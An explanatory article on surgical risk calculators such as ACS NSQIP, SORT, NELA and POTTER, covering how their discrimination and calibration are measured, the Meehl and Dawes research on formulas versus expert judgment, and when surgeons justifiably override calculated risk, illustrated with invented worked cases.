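# Surgical Risk Scores and Surgeons' Judgment: When Surgeons Override the Calculated Risk, and Why Emergency Operations Are Hard to Predict

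## How a surgical risk score is made and what overriding it means

A surgical risk score is a formula that estimates the probability of an outcome, usually death within 30 days, from facts about the patient and the planned operation. Statisticians build these formulas from registries, which are databases where many hospitals record their operations and outcomes using the same definitions. Surgeons and anaesthetists use the scores to advise patients and plan care after surgery, and health services use them to compare hospitals. Surgeons also estimate risk themselves, from experience and from examining the patient, and their estimates often differ from the score. Clinicians override a score when they replace, adjust or disregard the calculated risk because of their own assessment.

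In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman comes into hospital at night with a blocked small bowel. She has high blood pressure and mild lung disease, and she manages at home without help. A junior doctor enters her details into a risk calculator, which returns a 4% risk of death within 30 days. The senior surgeon examines her and puts the risk nearer 20%. She has lost a lot of weight since the spring. Her abdomen is also more tender than the scan explains, so the surgeon suspects that part of the bowel has lost its blood supply.

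The difference between 4% and 20% can affect whether the team operates at all. A blocked bowel sometimes clears with fluids and a tube into the stomach, and a team that puts her risk of death from surgery at 20% has more reason to try that first than a team that puts it at 4%. But if she has dead bowel, she will probably die without surgery, so suspecting it raises the estimated risk of waiting as well as that of operating. The calculator doesn't estimate the risk of waiting. The difference also affects whether her family is told that she should survive or that one in five patients like her dies.

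Overriding a score can also affect whether a patient gets an intensive care bed. In England and Wales, the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (NELA) follows patients who have an emergency laparotomy, urgent abdominal surgery for conditions such as a perforated, blocked or blood-starved bowel. The audit's glossary, from the Royal College of Anaesthetists, counts every patient as high-risk unless the NELA risk score is below 5% and the clinicians also judged the risk to be low. If the woman's 4% is her NELA score, the surgeon's worry is enough to make her high-risk. If her score were 5% or more, she would be high-risk even if the surgeon thought the risk was low. The label doesn't guarantee a critical care bed. NELA's *Year 10 Report Launch* reports that 77.6% of high-risk patients went to critical care after surgery, while 16.5% went to an ordinary ward. Summary figures from the Royal College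 of Anaesthetists class 52.9% of the audit's patients as high-risk and show that 81.3% had a formal risk assessment before surgery. In the audit's second year, 2014–15, NELA (2016) found a documented assessment in 64%.

### From registry to number

Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues built the American College of Surgeons' online risk calculator (the ACS calculator) from the College's registry, the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), and described it in *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (2013). At each member hospital, trained reviewers record the patient's condition before the operation and what happened in the 30 days after it. If the notes don't show the outcome, the reviewers contact patients who have gone home, so deaths outside the hospital are also counted. The team used data from 1,414,006 operations at 393 hospitals between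 January 2009 and June 2012. About 11% were emergencies, and 18,909 patients (1.3%) died. The registry excludes trauma and transplant surgery.

The team picked 21 inputs from the registry. Each had to predict outcomes, make clinical sense, and be something a surgeon would normally know before operating. The inputs include age band, sex, body mass index, whether the patient can live independently, sepsis, kidney failure, dependence on a ventilator, and ASA class, a grade of general health from healthy to moribund. ASA class is a clinician's opinion, and two clinicians may grade the same patient differently, so the calculation includes some judgment even before anyone overrides it. Urgency is recorded only as emergency or not. A stable patient with appendicitis and a patient in shock from a burst colon can both be entered as emergencies, so the difference between them has to be captured by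 the other fields, mainly sepsis and ASA class.

The operation itself was harder to model because American hospitals label procedures with billing codes, and the data contained 2,805 of them, some of which occurred only once. The team first ran a preliminary model to estimate a baseline risk for each code, then used that baseline as another input to the main model. The public calculator offered only the 1,557 codes with at least 25 recorded cases.

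The main model was a logistic regression, which has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of death and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each x is an input (for example, 1 if the patient has sepsis and 0 if not), and each b is its weight. A computer finds the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, adding a weight on the right multiplies the odds.

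The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) is a short British score whose weights are public. Medical Algorithms' *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) of Protopapa et al* lists a weight of 2.452 for an immediate operation and zero for an elective one, so an immediate operation multiplies the odds of death by about 11.6. This raises a 1% risk to about 10.5%, and a 10% risk to about 56%. The multiplier is the same for every patient, which is a strong assumption. Urgency could easily matter more in some patients than in others, and a plain logistic model misses that unless someone adds a term for it.

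Bilimoria and colleagues fitted eight such models, one for each 30-day outcome: death, a composite of complications, and six specific complications such as pneumonia and renal failure. Their method allowed for differences between hospitals, but the predictions left them out, so a patient gets the same figure wherever the operation takes place.

The calculator has since moved from logistic regression to extreme gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, as Cohen, Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 in *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator*. They trained it on 80% of 5,020,713 operations from 2016 to 2020. The method builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree can split on urgency and then on age within the emergencies, so the method picks up combinations of inputs without anyone specifying them beforehand.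 The same team, all employees of the College, compared the universal calculator with ones they built from the same inputs for six particular operations. The universal one ranked patients slightly better, probably because it had far more data to learn from, but they thought the difference too small to matter in practice.

The version now online is 4.0.4, and its parameters were last updated in April 2026, according to the American College of Surgeons' *ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*. The data come from 874 hospitals, and the tool uses 20 patient characteristics plus the procedure code (American College of Surgeons, *About the ACS Risk Calculator*). Urgency is still entered as yes or no, and blood results are still left out because a surgeon may not have them when discussing consent. According to the College's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*, users should leave an unknown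 item at its default, which is usually "No". If a confused patient arrives at night with no old notes, a heart condition that nobody has found out about is therefore entered as absent.

Bilimoria and colleagues meant the tool for both emergency and planned surgery, but they correctly expected official encouragement only for its use in planned surgery. The quality measure from CMS (2025), the US agency that runs Medicare, credits surgeons for calculating a patient's personal risks and discussing them before non-emergency operations.

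Four other scores recur in this literature, and *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes three of them. P-POSSUM reweights an older score built from 1,372 patients in Liverpool in 1988–89. It combines 12 physiological measurements with six facts about the operation. SORT uses six facts available before surgery to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. NCEPOD's *The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)* records that the web version gained a field for the clinician's own estimate in 2020. The NELA score covers only emergency laparotomy. Its makers wanted to compare hospitals fairly, and clinicians later began using it for individual patients. POTTER is a decision-tree calculator trained on the emergency operations in NSQIP, and the American College of Surgeons' *Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (2025) describes it as widely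 used.

### Ranking patients and getting the percentages right

A risk score can be good at discrimination, calibration, or both, and much of the argument about overriding scores depends on which one people mean. A score discriminates well if the patients who die tend to have higher predicted risks than the patients who live. It is well calibrated if its percentages are right, so that about 10 out of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. An example with five invented patients shows the difference.

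| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Squared error | Risk if tripled | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Died | 0.490 | 90% | 0.010 |
| B | 10% | Survived | 0.010 | 30% | 0.090 |
| C | 8% | Died | 0.846 | 24% | 0.578 |
| D | 5% | Survived | 0.003 | 15% | 0.023 |
| E | 2% | Survived | 0.000 | 6% | 0.004 |

The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic, also called AUC or AUROC. Each patient who died is paired with each patient who survived, and the c-statistic is the proportion of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. With two deaths (A and C) and three survivors (B, D and E), there are six pairs. Patient A had a higher predicted risk than all three survivors, and patient C had a higher predicted risk than D and E but not B, so the c-statistic is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would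 give 1.0.

The predictions look good by that measure, but the percentages are far too low. They add up to 0.55 expected deaths, and two people died. The observed-to-expected ratio, actual deaths divided by expected deaths, is therefore 3.6. A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than the score predicted. The c-statistic can't detect this problem because it depends only on how the patients are ranked. Tripling every prediction would lower the ratio to 1.2 but leave the ranking, and so the c-statistic of 0.83, unchanged.

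Both faults worsen the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. The original predictions score 0.27 and the tripled ones 0.14. For comparison, predicting the overall death rate of 40% for every patient scores 0.24, so the original predictions do worse than that even though they rank the patients well.

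An observed-to-expected ratio near 1 can also mislead. Suppose a score predicts 10 deaths among 100 fit patients and 10 among 100 frail ones, but 2 fit patients and 18 frail ones die. The overall ratio is 1.0, even though the score predicted five times as many deaths as occurred among the fit patients and just over half as many as occurred among the frail ones.

Real data show the same split between ranking and percentages. Ergin, Ergin and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, tested version 4.0.4 on 198 emergency operations for bowel cancer in Istanbul. The calculator ranked patients fairly well by their risk of pneumonia, with a c-statistic of 0.768, but 50 patients developed it against 14.4 expected, an observed-to-expected ratio of 3.48. For death it did well on both counts, with a c-statistic of 0.882 and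 25 deaths against 24.3 expected, though with so few deaths the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.52. Some of the pneumonia gap may come from definitions, since the hospital used its doctors' routine diagnoses rather than the registry's criteria. Local custom also matters. The calculator predicted that about 56 patients would go to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, as Americans often do, but only four did.

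In 2013, Bilimoria and colleagues reported that the ACS calculator had a c-statistic of 0.944 for death and 0.816 for the composite of complications. Its Brier score for death was 0.011, compared with 0.0132 for giving every patient the average risk, so the individual predictions reduced the error by roughly a sixth. They calculated these figures on the same operations they had used to build the model, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is, but building it on two years of data and testing it on the third made no important difference.

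The 0.944 is also partly due to the wide range of operations in the registry. It is easy to rank a patient with a dying bowel as higher risk than one having a hernia repair. Among 88,334 colon operations alone, the c-statistic for death was 0.914, and among those for a bowel short of blood it was 0.780. Cohen and colleagues point out that a lower c-statistic in a narrower group doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, because similar patients are harder to rank by any method. That is fair, but a surgeon assessing a sick patient in an emergency is working within a narrow group.

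The colon data also allow a rough check of the predicted death rates. The 2013 model did not include the reason for surgery. Combining its average predictions for patients who died and those who lived gives a predicted death rate of about 22.5% for patients whose bowel was short of blood, compared with an actual rate of 25.0%. For diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the colon wall, the predicted rate was about 2.2% and the actual rate was 1.3%. For obstruction or perforation, the two rates were almost identical, at 11.4%. The errors were modest, but as one would expect given the missing information, the model underestimated the risk for the most dangerous condition and overestimated it for the mildest.

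Miscalibration can be fixed. A later analysis of 2.7 million NSQIP records, according to OR Manager, found that the calculator slightly overestimated risk for the safest and the sickest patients and underestimated it for those in between. Recalibration corrected these errors. But scores need recalibrating again as surgery and patients change. Bedford and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a heart surgery score that eventually predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. NELA reset the weights in its own score in October 2020, after the national death rate from emergency laparotomy had fallen. Before then, a surgeon who felt that the NELA score was too high may have been right about the average without knowing anything special about the patient.

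### What a 20% risk says about one patient

A predicted risk of 20% means that about 20 out of 100 patients with the same data entered will die. The prediction describes the group, so one patient's death or survival doesn't show that it was wrong.

For example, in the 2013 colon data, patients who died had a mean predicted risk of about 29%, compared with about 3% for survivors. That is a large difference, but even the patients who died were, on average, predicted to be more likely to live than die. *Beyond high-risk*, an analysis of the NELA patients with the highest predicted risk, found that 17% of those at 80% or more were alive 90 days later. Surgeons will remember such patients, and some patients at this predicted risk should survive if the score is well calibrated.

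One patient's outcome is only weak evidence of whether the surgeon or the calculator predicts better. The death of the woman with the blocked bowel would be five times as likely under the surgeon's estimate of 20% as under the calculator's 4%. She will probably live on either estimate, and her survival would be only 1.2 times as likely under the calculator's estimate as under the surgeon's. Over 100 such patients, the two forecasts would differ by 16 deaths, which is too large a difference to be often obscured by chance, so comparing the two requires studies with many patients.

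Both figures can be right. If 40 of 1,000 patients whose entries match hers exactly die, the 4% is perfectly calibrated. But if 50 of the 1,000 also have the tenderness that worries the surgeon, and 10 of those 50 die, the risk is 20% for them and about 3% for the other 950. The surgeon has moved her into the smaller group, using a finding that the calculator has no field for.

The 20% is the weak point because nobody has counted the 50 patients. The surgeon is recalling a handful, and the deaths may stand out. The calculation may also already include some of what worries the surgeon. Bilimoria and colleagues warned that illnesses without their own field may be captured indirectly by the other inputs, in which case adding them by hand would improve nothing. For instance, weight loss may already have raised her ASA class.

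The calculated risk also has a margin of error, which a single percentage doesn't show. Bedford and colleagues describe RUNE, a model built from NELA data that gives a range of possible risks for each patient to account for imprecise weights and missing test results.

### Changing the number, ignoring it, or deciding against it

The word "override" covers three different acts, and they call for different evidence.

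A surgeon can change the number. The woman's surgeon does this by writing 20% in the notes instead of 4%. Some calculators also have a setting for it, and since 2013 the ACS calculator has let surgeons raise the risk but not lower it. The changed figure is still a forecast, so with enough patients, researchers can compare the surgeons' figures with the calculator's on c-statistic, calibration and Brier score.

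A surgeon can also ignore the number, or never calculate it. This is probably the most common of the three and leaves the least evidence to study. Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, asked surgical and anaesthetic teams at 274 hospitals in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand how they had estimated each patient's risk of death. For 78.9% of 22,631 planned and urgent operations, the teams had used only clinical judgment, ASA class or both. They had used P-POSSUM, the most popular formal score, for 6.2% and SORT for 3.3%. Many of the teams that relied on judgment or ASA class had presumably never looked at a formal score, let alone rejected one. Unless somebody asks for an estimate in advance, as these researchers did, there is no forecast to compare with the outcome.

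Finally, a surgeon or a patient can accept the number and still decide against what it seems to suggest. The woman might believe the 20% and refuse the operation because she dreads spending the rest of her life in a nursing home. Another patient might have a 60% risk of dying after surgery, and the surgeon might operate anyway because death is nearly certain otherwise. They all accept the forecast, so a count of deaths cannot show that they chose wrongly. The right choice depends on what the patient wants and what would happen without the operation. *Beyond high-risk* recommends that clinicians focus their conversations with patients at extreme risk on how each patient weighs length of life against quality of life, and a 30-day risk of death covers only a small part of that.

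## The case for keeping to the score

The argument for keeping to the score comes from psychology and predates the surgical calculators. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the facts and makes a judgment. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the professionals in all of them, allowing for a statistical error in one.

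The earliest known comparison of a score with expert judgment dates from 1928. Using the records of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting which men would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

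Grove and several colleagues later carried out a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 136 studies of health or human behaviour that had compared the two methods. They counted one method as better only if its advantage was at least about as large as getting 60% of predictions right instead of 50%. Grove and Meehl report that, by this rule, formulas were better in 64 studies, professionals were better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives almost the same counts, 63, 8 and 65, for the version published in 2000.

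In most of the studies, the professionals had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more information than they did. Experience and training made little difference to how well they did compared with the formula. The eight studies in which professionals did better had no obvious feature in common, so they don't identify a type of prediction that should be left to people. When a clinician claims to be an exception, Grove and Meehl ask for a record of past predictions and how they turned out, which few surgeons could produce.

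In nearly half the studies, though, the formula and the professionals tied. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper, but that reasoning is weaker in surgery, where the surgeon has to examine the patient anyway. For surgeons, the counts mainly show that professionals who replace a formula's prediction with their own seldom improve on it.

### Why people lose to simple formulas

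The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that experts know which facts matter but are bad at putting them together. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom eventually died. Expert doctors looked at each patient's biopsy, recorded its features and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression formula based on the features those same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

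The formula doesn't need finely tuned weights. At the University of Oregon, Dawes gave equal weight to psychology graduate students' entrance test scores, their college grades and how selective their colleges were. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings teachers later gave the students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could calculate that figure for only 23 of the 111 students.

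Inconsistency seems to explain much of the difference. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the test scores. Dawes reports that 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's own weights the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that human judgments vary a great deal for no good reason.

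A surgeon who is tired, or who lost a similar patient last week, might estimate a patient's risk at 25% when they would have said 5% on another day. Suppose the true risk is 15% and the surgeon says 5% half the time and 25% the other half. The surgeon is right on average, but the expected Brier score is 0.1375, which is worse than the 0.1275 for saying 15% every time. A calculator avoids this error because the same entries always give the same number. It can still be consistently wrong, as the ACS calculator was about pneumonia in Istanbul, but a hospital can measure a consistent error and correct it.

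### Whether emergency surgery teaches good intuition

Some experts have remarkable intuition. Gary Klein became known for studying fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, and Daniel Kahneman for studying errors of judgment. When they wrote together, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted, for example, that experienced nurses in newborn intensive care units could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Some of the signs the nurses used were not yet in the medical literature.

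Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable signs of what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people feel just as sure of intuitions that have no skill behind them. They also warned that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another without noticing where their skill ends.

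Emergency surgery probably meets the regularity condition reasonably well. Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as an environment of "fairly high validity", and the success of risk scores shows that sepsis, age and poor general health predict death.

It does less well on practice and feedback. Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues (2023), in *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator*, report on every adult who had emergency surgery under the general surgeons of a hospital in Sorocaba, Brazil, over nine months. Of the 194 patients, 20 died. Fifty had appendicitis, 21 had a perforation and 19 had an obstruction. Only six had an abdominal emergency caused by a failing blood supply, the condition the surgeon fears in the woman with the blocked bowel.

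Six cases in nine months is about eight a year for the whole department. If the true risk of death is 25%, as it was for patients in the 2013 ACS data with a poor blood supply to the colon, there is a one in ten chance that none of the eight will die and about a one in nine chance that at least four will. One surgeon might therefore finish the year thinking the operation is fairly safe, while another might think it kills half the patients, even though the true risk was the same for both. A larger hospital has more cases but divides them among more surgeons.

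The quality of the feedback depends on what the surgeon is judging. If the team operates on a patient with suspected dead bowel, the surgeon finds out within hours whether the suspicion was right, so surgeons can plausibly become skilled at recognising it. The risk of death within 30 days is harder to learn to estimate. A patient may die in the fourth week, on another ward or at home, and the surgeon may never connect the death with a figure written on the night of admission. Surgeons who are good at the diagnosis could easily assume they are equally good at estimating the risk.

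The surgeon's prediction can also change the outcome. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Similarly, a surgeon could decide against operating because a patient seems bound to die. The patient's death then seems to confirm the judgment, even if an operation would have worked. A surgeon's worry can also get a patient an intensive care bed. If the patient survives, the surgeon can't tell whether the worry was excessive or the bed saved the patient's life.

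Kahneman and Klein's requirements for using a formula include a measurable outcome, many similar cases, confidence that the formula uses the right facts, and conditions that won't soon change. Emergency surgery easily meets the first two. Change over time is manageable if someone keeps recalibrating the score. Whether the scores use the right facts is much more open to dispute.

### How POTTER deals with emergencies

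Surgeons who distrust scores in emergencies often call them too crude. The ACS calculator's data come mostly from planned operations, and many scores assume that each risk factor adds the same amount of risk whatever else is wrong with the patient. *Validation of the emergency surgery score (ESS) in a UK patient population* notes that even the NELA score and the Emergency Surgery Score, both designed for emergencies, make that assumption.

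POTTER's makers agreed with the complaint and tried to fix the problem with a better formula. They were surgeons from Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard working with mathematicians from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2018) describes how they built the model from the records of all 382,960 emergency surgery patients in the NSQIP registry from 2007 to 2013. Leaving out planned operations meant the model was trained only on patients like those it would be used on.

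They used a method called optimal classification trees. A classification tree starts with all the patients in one group. A computer searches for the question, such as whether the patient has sepsis, that best separates patients who died from those who lived. It then searches for the best question for each of the two new groups, which may be different, and continues until more splitting no longer improves the predictions. A new patient's answers place them in one of the final groups, and their predicted risk is the death rate in that group.

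Ordinary tree methods choose questions one at a time, without revising earlier choices. The "optimal" method chooses the questions together, so it can start with one that looks slightly worse by itself but makes the later questions more useful.

A tree can detect patterns that an additive model misses, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 emergency patients fall into four groups. Albumin is a blood protein that tends to be low in people who are malnourished or very ill. Suppose also that a low level is dangerous only if the patient has sepsis.

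| Group | Patients | Actual death rate | Additive logistic model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sepsis, normal albumin | 6,000 | 2% | 1.3% | 2% |
| No sepsis, low albumin | 2,000 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis, normal albumin | 1,500 | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Sepsis, low albumin | 500 | 40% | 32% | 40% |

Low albumin multiplies the odds of death by 6 in patients with sepsis and has no effect on the odds in everyone else. The additive model has to use one multiplier for everybody, and the best fit is about 3.2. This doubles the predicted risk for the 2,000 patients with low albumin but no sepsis. The model also predicts a risk of 32% for the sickest 500, who have both, and a surgeon who thought that was too low would be right. The tree splits patients by sepsis first, then splits only those with sepsis by albumin. It therefore gets the risk right for all four groups, and the surgeon no longer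 has that reason to override it.

Statisticians have to know which of such combinations to add as terms to a logistic model. The 21 inputs of the original ACS calculator make 210 possible pairs and 1,330 possible sets of three.

*Mobile Device Application Helps Predict Postoperative Complications* (Altieri, Loftus and colleagues, 2023) describes the POTTER app, in which the user chooses an outcome, either death or one of 18 complications, then answers questions that each depend on the previous answer. Bertsimas and colleagues report that predicting death takes 4 to 11 questions. That is fewer than the ACS calculator needs, which is useful in the middle of the night.

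Bertsimas and colleagues then tested POTTER on the registry's patients from 2014. Its c-statistic for death was 0.916, compared with 0.898 for the ACS calculator, 0.891 for the Emergency Surgery Score and 0.874 for ASA class alone.

This improvement is real but small, and it concerns only how well the scores rank patients. Grove and Meehl would probably have expected a small gain. In their meta-analysis, apart from one unusually large study, formulas that allowed for such combinations were right only about two percentage points more often than simpler ones. ASA class also did well for a single grade, which fits Dawes's view that experts are good at describing a patient.

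POTTER has other weaknesses. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* points out that its trees have hundreds of branching points, so a surgeon can follow one patient's path but can't easily grasp the whole model. It also notes that random forests, which combine many trees, predict somewhat better. Altieri and colleagues, themselves surgeons, warn that POTTER's American data from 2007 to 2013 may not fit other countries or later years. Where machine learning predicts no better than ordinary regression, they would choose regression because clinicians find it easier to interpret. Several later studies, including the one in Sorocaba, tested POTTER on new patients.

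### The rare fact that should settle the matter

A patient may have something that even a good formula doesn't cover. Meehl raised this objection himself in 1954. He imagined a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher who then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast shouldn't stick to the 84%. Grove and Meehl also admit that, although each such fact may be very rare, there could be so many kinds that a sizeable share of patients have one.

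Defenders of the score reply that if clinicians were good at spotting decisive facts that a formula leaves out, the studies would show it. Suppose a surgeon and a formula each predict whether 1,000 patients will live or die, and they agree about 900. Any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the other 100. If the surgeon is right about 60 of those, the formula is right about 40, so the surgeon predicts 20 more patients correctly. But in the studies, professionals were hardly ever more accurate than the formula, so their overrides must have been wrong at least about as often as they were right.

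The argument also works for percentages, since a surgeon who changes some of a calculator's predictions affects the total error only through those changes. But its conclusion depends entirely on whether surgeons or scores predict better overall. If surgeons did, the same arithmetic would show that their overrides helped.

Grove and Meehl think clinicians see too many broken-leg exceptions because they remember the times when overriding the formula would have prevented a mistake and forget the times when it would have caused one. The hip cast is a convincing exception because anyone can see it and everyone knows what it does. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker on both counts. Two surgeons might disagree about how tender the woman's abdomen is, and tenderness that the scan doesn't explain isn't always a sign of dead bowel.

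But the studies don't show that every kind of override fails. Suppose the surgeon disagrees with the formula 100 times. Ten of these disagreements are deliberate exceptions for a true broken leg, and the surgeon is right about all 10. The other 90 come from weighing the ordinary facts differently or inconsistently, and the surgeon is right about 35 of them. The surgeon is then right about 45 of the 100 and loses to the formula overall. Grove and Meehl accepted in 1996 that this could be happening, and they knew of no study that had looked into it. Discouraging only the 10 good overrides would make the surgeon's predictions worse.

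If research did show this, Grove and Meehl would advise clinicians to follow the formula in general and to "set a high threshold" for overriding it. The woman's surgeon would then not raise the 4% for her weight loss, which may already have raised her ASA class. A scan showing that most of her small bowel was dead would clearly justify a higher figure. The unexplained tenderness falls between the two, and Grove and Meehl give no rule for deciding whether it is enough.

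## The case for overriding the score, above all in an emergency

Critics of risk scores start from the broken-leg case, which Grove and Meehl treat as a rare exception. A formula uses only the facts entered into it, so if a surgeon knows another fact that clearly changes the risk, leaving it out makes the forecast worse. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport made a more extreme version of this objection. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, that doesn't mean a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. Taken literally, this would rule out every forecast, including the surgeon's 20% for the woman with the blocked bowel. The milder, useful version is that each patient belongs to many groups, and the calculator gives the death rate for only one of them.

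The statistics support the milder version. A forecaster who learns an extra fact and weighs it correctly can't do worse on average than one without it. In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 invented patients whose entries match the woman's die. Giving all of them a 4% risk produces an expected Brier score of 0.0384. Giving 20% to the 50 with unexplained tenderness and 3.2% to the other 950 lowers it to 0.0371.

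That is an improvement of only 3.5%, even though the forecast for one patient in twenty has risen fivefold. This weakens the argument that if clinicians were good at spotting decisive facts, studies would show it, because these 50 patients would barely affect a comparison of average accuracy. If the surgeon also put the other 950 at 7%, the extra error would more than cancel the gain, leaving the surgeon with a slightly worse record than the calculator despite being right about the patients who mattered most.

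All this assumes that surgeons really do have such facts, and that the score doesn't already cover them by another route.

### What surgeons add

Surgeons who put the risk higher than the calculated figure usually cite something they have seen or expect to find, such as how the patient looks. A man who is grey, clammy and too breathless to finish a sentence can have the same pulse and blood pressure as a man who is sitting up and asking for water.

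The ACS calculator can also miss frailty. It takes into account whether patients can look after themselves, but someone who still cooks and dresses alone may have lost too much muscle to cough properly after surgery. Evans, Raveshia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of sarcopenia and myosteatosis to determine the impact on mortality*, cite British studies in which up to 20% of patients having emergency laparotomy were frail, and the frailer ones died about three times as often as patients in general.

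Surgeons also consider the operation itself. Earlier surgery leaves adhesions, bands of scar tissue that can glue loops of bowel together. Separating the loops may take hours and may tear the bowel. The 2013 calculator by Bilimoria and colleagues has no input for previous abdominal operations.

A surgeon may also have reason to override the score when the hospital has no bowel specialist on duty and no free intensive care bed, as can happen at three in the morning. Bilimoria and colleagues argue that differences between surgeons and hospitals matter much less than the patient's own illnesses. That may be true of hospital averages, but they are a poor guide to one badly staffed night. Hajibandeh (2025), in *Modern Predictors of Mortality in Patients Undergoing Emergency Laparotomy*, examined the surgeon's seniority, the surgeon's specialty and weekend operating as possible predictors. None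 of them was among the seven variables he tested together for his final model, so that analysis can't show whether they would improve its predictions.

Bilimoria and colleagues answer more generally that ten or fewer variables can provide most of the risk adjustment, citing research on comparing hospitals. Such comparisons can ignore rare facts about patients because these tend to even out over a hospital's thousands of patients, but a surgeon advising one patient has to consider any that apply to that patient.

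### Heart surgeons and the porcelain aorta

Planned heart surgery has one of the clearest examples of a broken-leg case. In aortic stenosis, the valve between the heart and the aorta, the body's main artery, becomes stiff and narrow. The traditional treatment is to open the chest, clamp the aorta and sew in a new valve. But in some patients calcium has hardened the wall of the aorta, a condition surgeons call porcelain aorta. Clamping it can break off fragments that travel to the brain and cause a stroke.

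The usual heart surgery scores mostly measure a patient's other illnesses and general reserve. They may therefore underestimate the danger of a porcelain aorta, according to *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation in Low-Risk and Younger Patients with Porcelain Aorta*, a 2026 review. The review also reports that doctors increasingly find porcelain aortas on scans of people with low scores.

The PARTNER trials tested a replacement valve that doctors deliver through a catheter, usually from an artery in the groin. The investigators had to decide which patients faced too much risk from open surgery. They could have relied on the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) score, which predicts the risk of death within 30 days, but they left the decision to surgeons.

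*Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Implantation for Aortic Stenosis in Patients Who Cannot Undergo Surgery* (Leon, Smith and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of 358 patients for whom surgeons had ruled out open surgery. To qualify, a patient needed at least a 50% predicted chance of dying within 30 days or of suffering a serious irreversible condition. At least two surgeons had to agree, and the trial's executive committee reviewed every case by conference call.

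The average STS score in this group was only 11.6%, and many patients had low scores. The surgeons' reasons included a porcelain aorta in 15.1% of patients, a deformed or radiation-damaged chest wall in 13.1%, lung disease that needed oxygen in 23.5%, and frailty in 23.1% of those assessed for it. The trial compared the catheter valve with standard care without valve replacement, so it can't show whether half the patients would have died or come to serious harm after open surgery.

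A later analysis gives the surgeons some indirect support. It covered 369 patients who received a catheter valve after surgeons had ruled out open surgery. Cardiovascular Business' *Technically inoperable patients fare best after TAVR* reports that 23% of them had purely technical obstacles, such as a porcelain aorta, while the others were too ill or frail. The patients with technical obstacles had a lower risk profile and were more likely to be alive two years later, according to CTSNet's *Stratification of Outcomes After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement According to Surgical Inoperability*. This is what one would expect if the technical obstacles were dangerous only in open surgery. These patients' low scores reflected their general health fairly well but did not account for the obstacles that ruled out open surgery.

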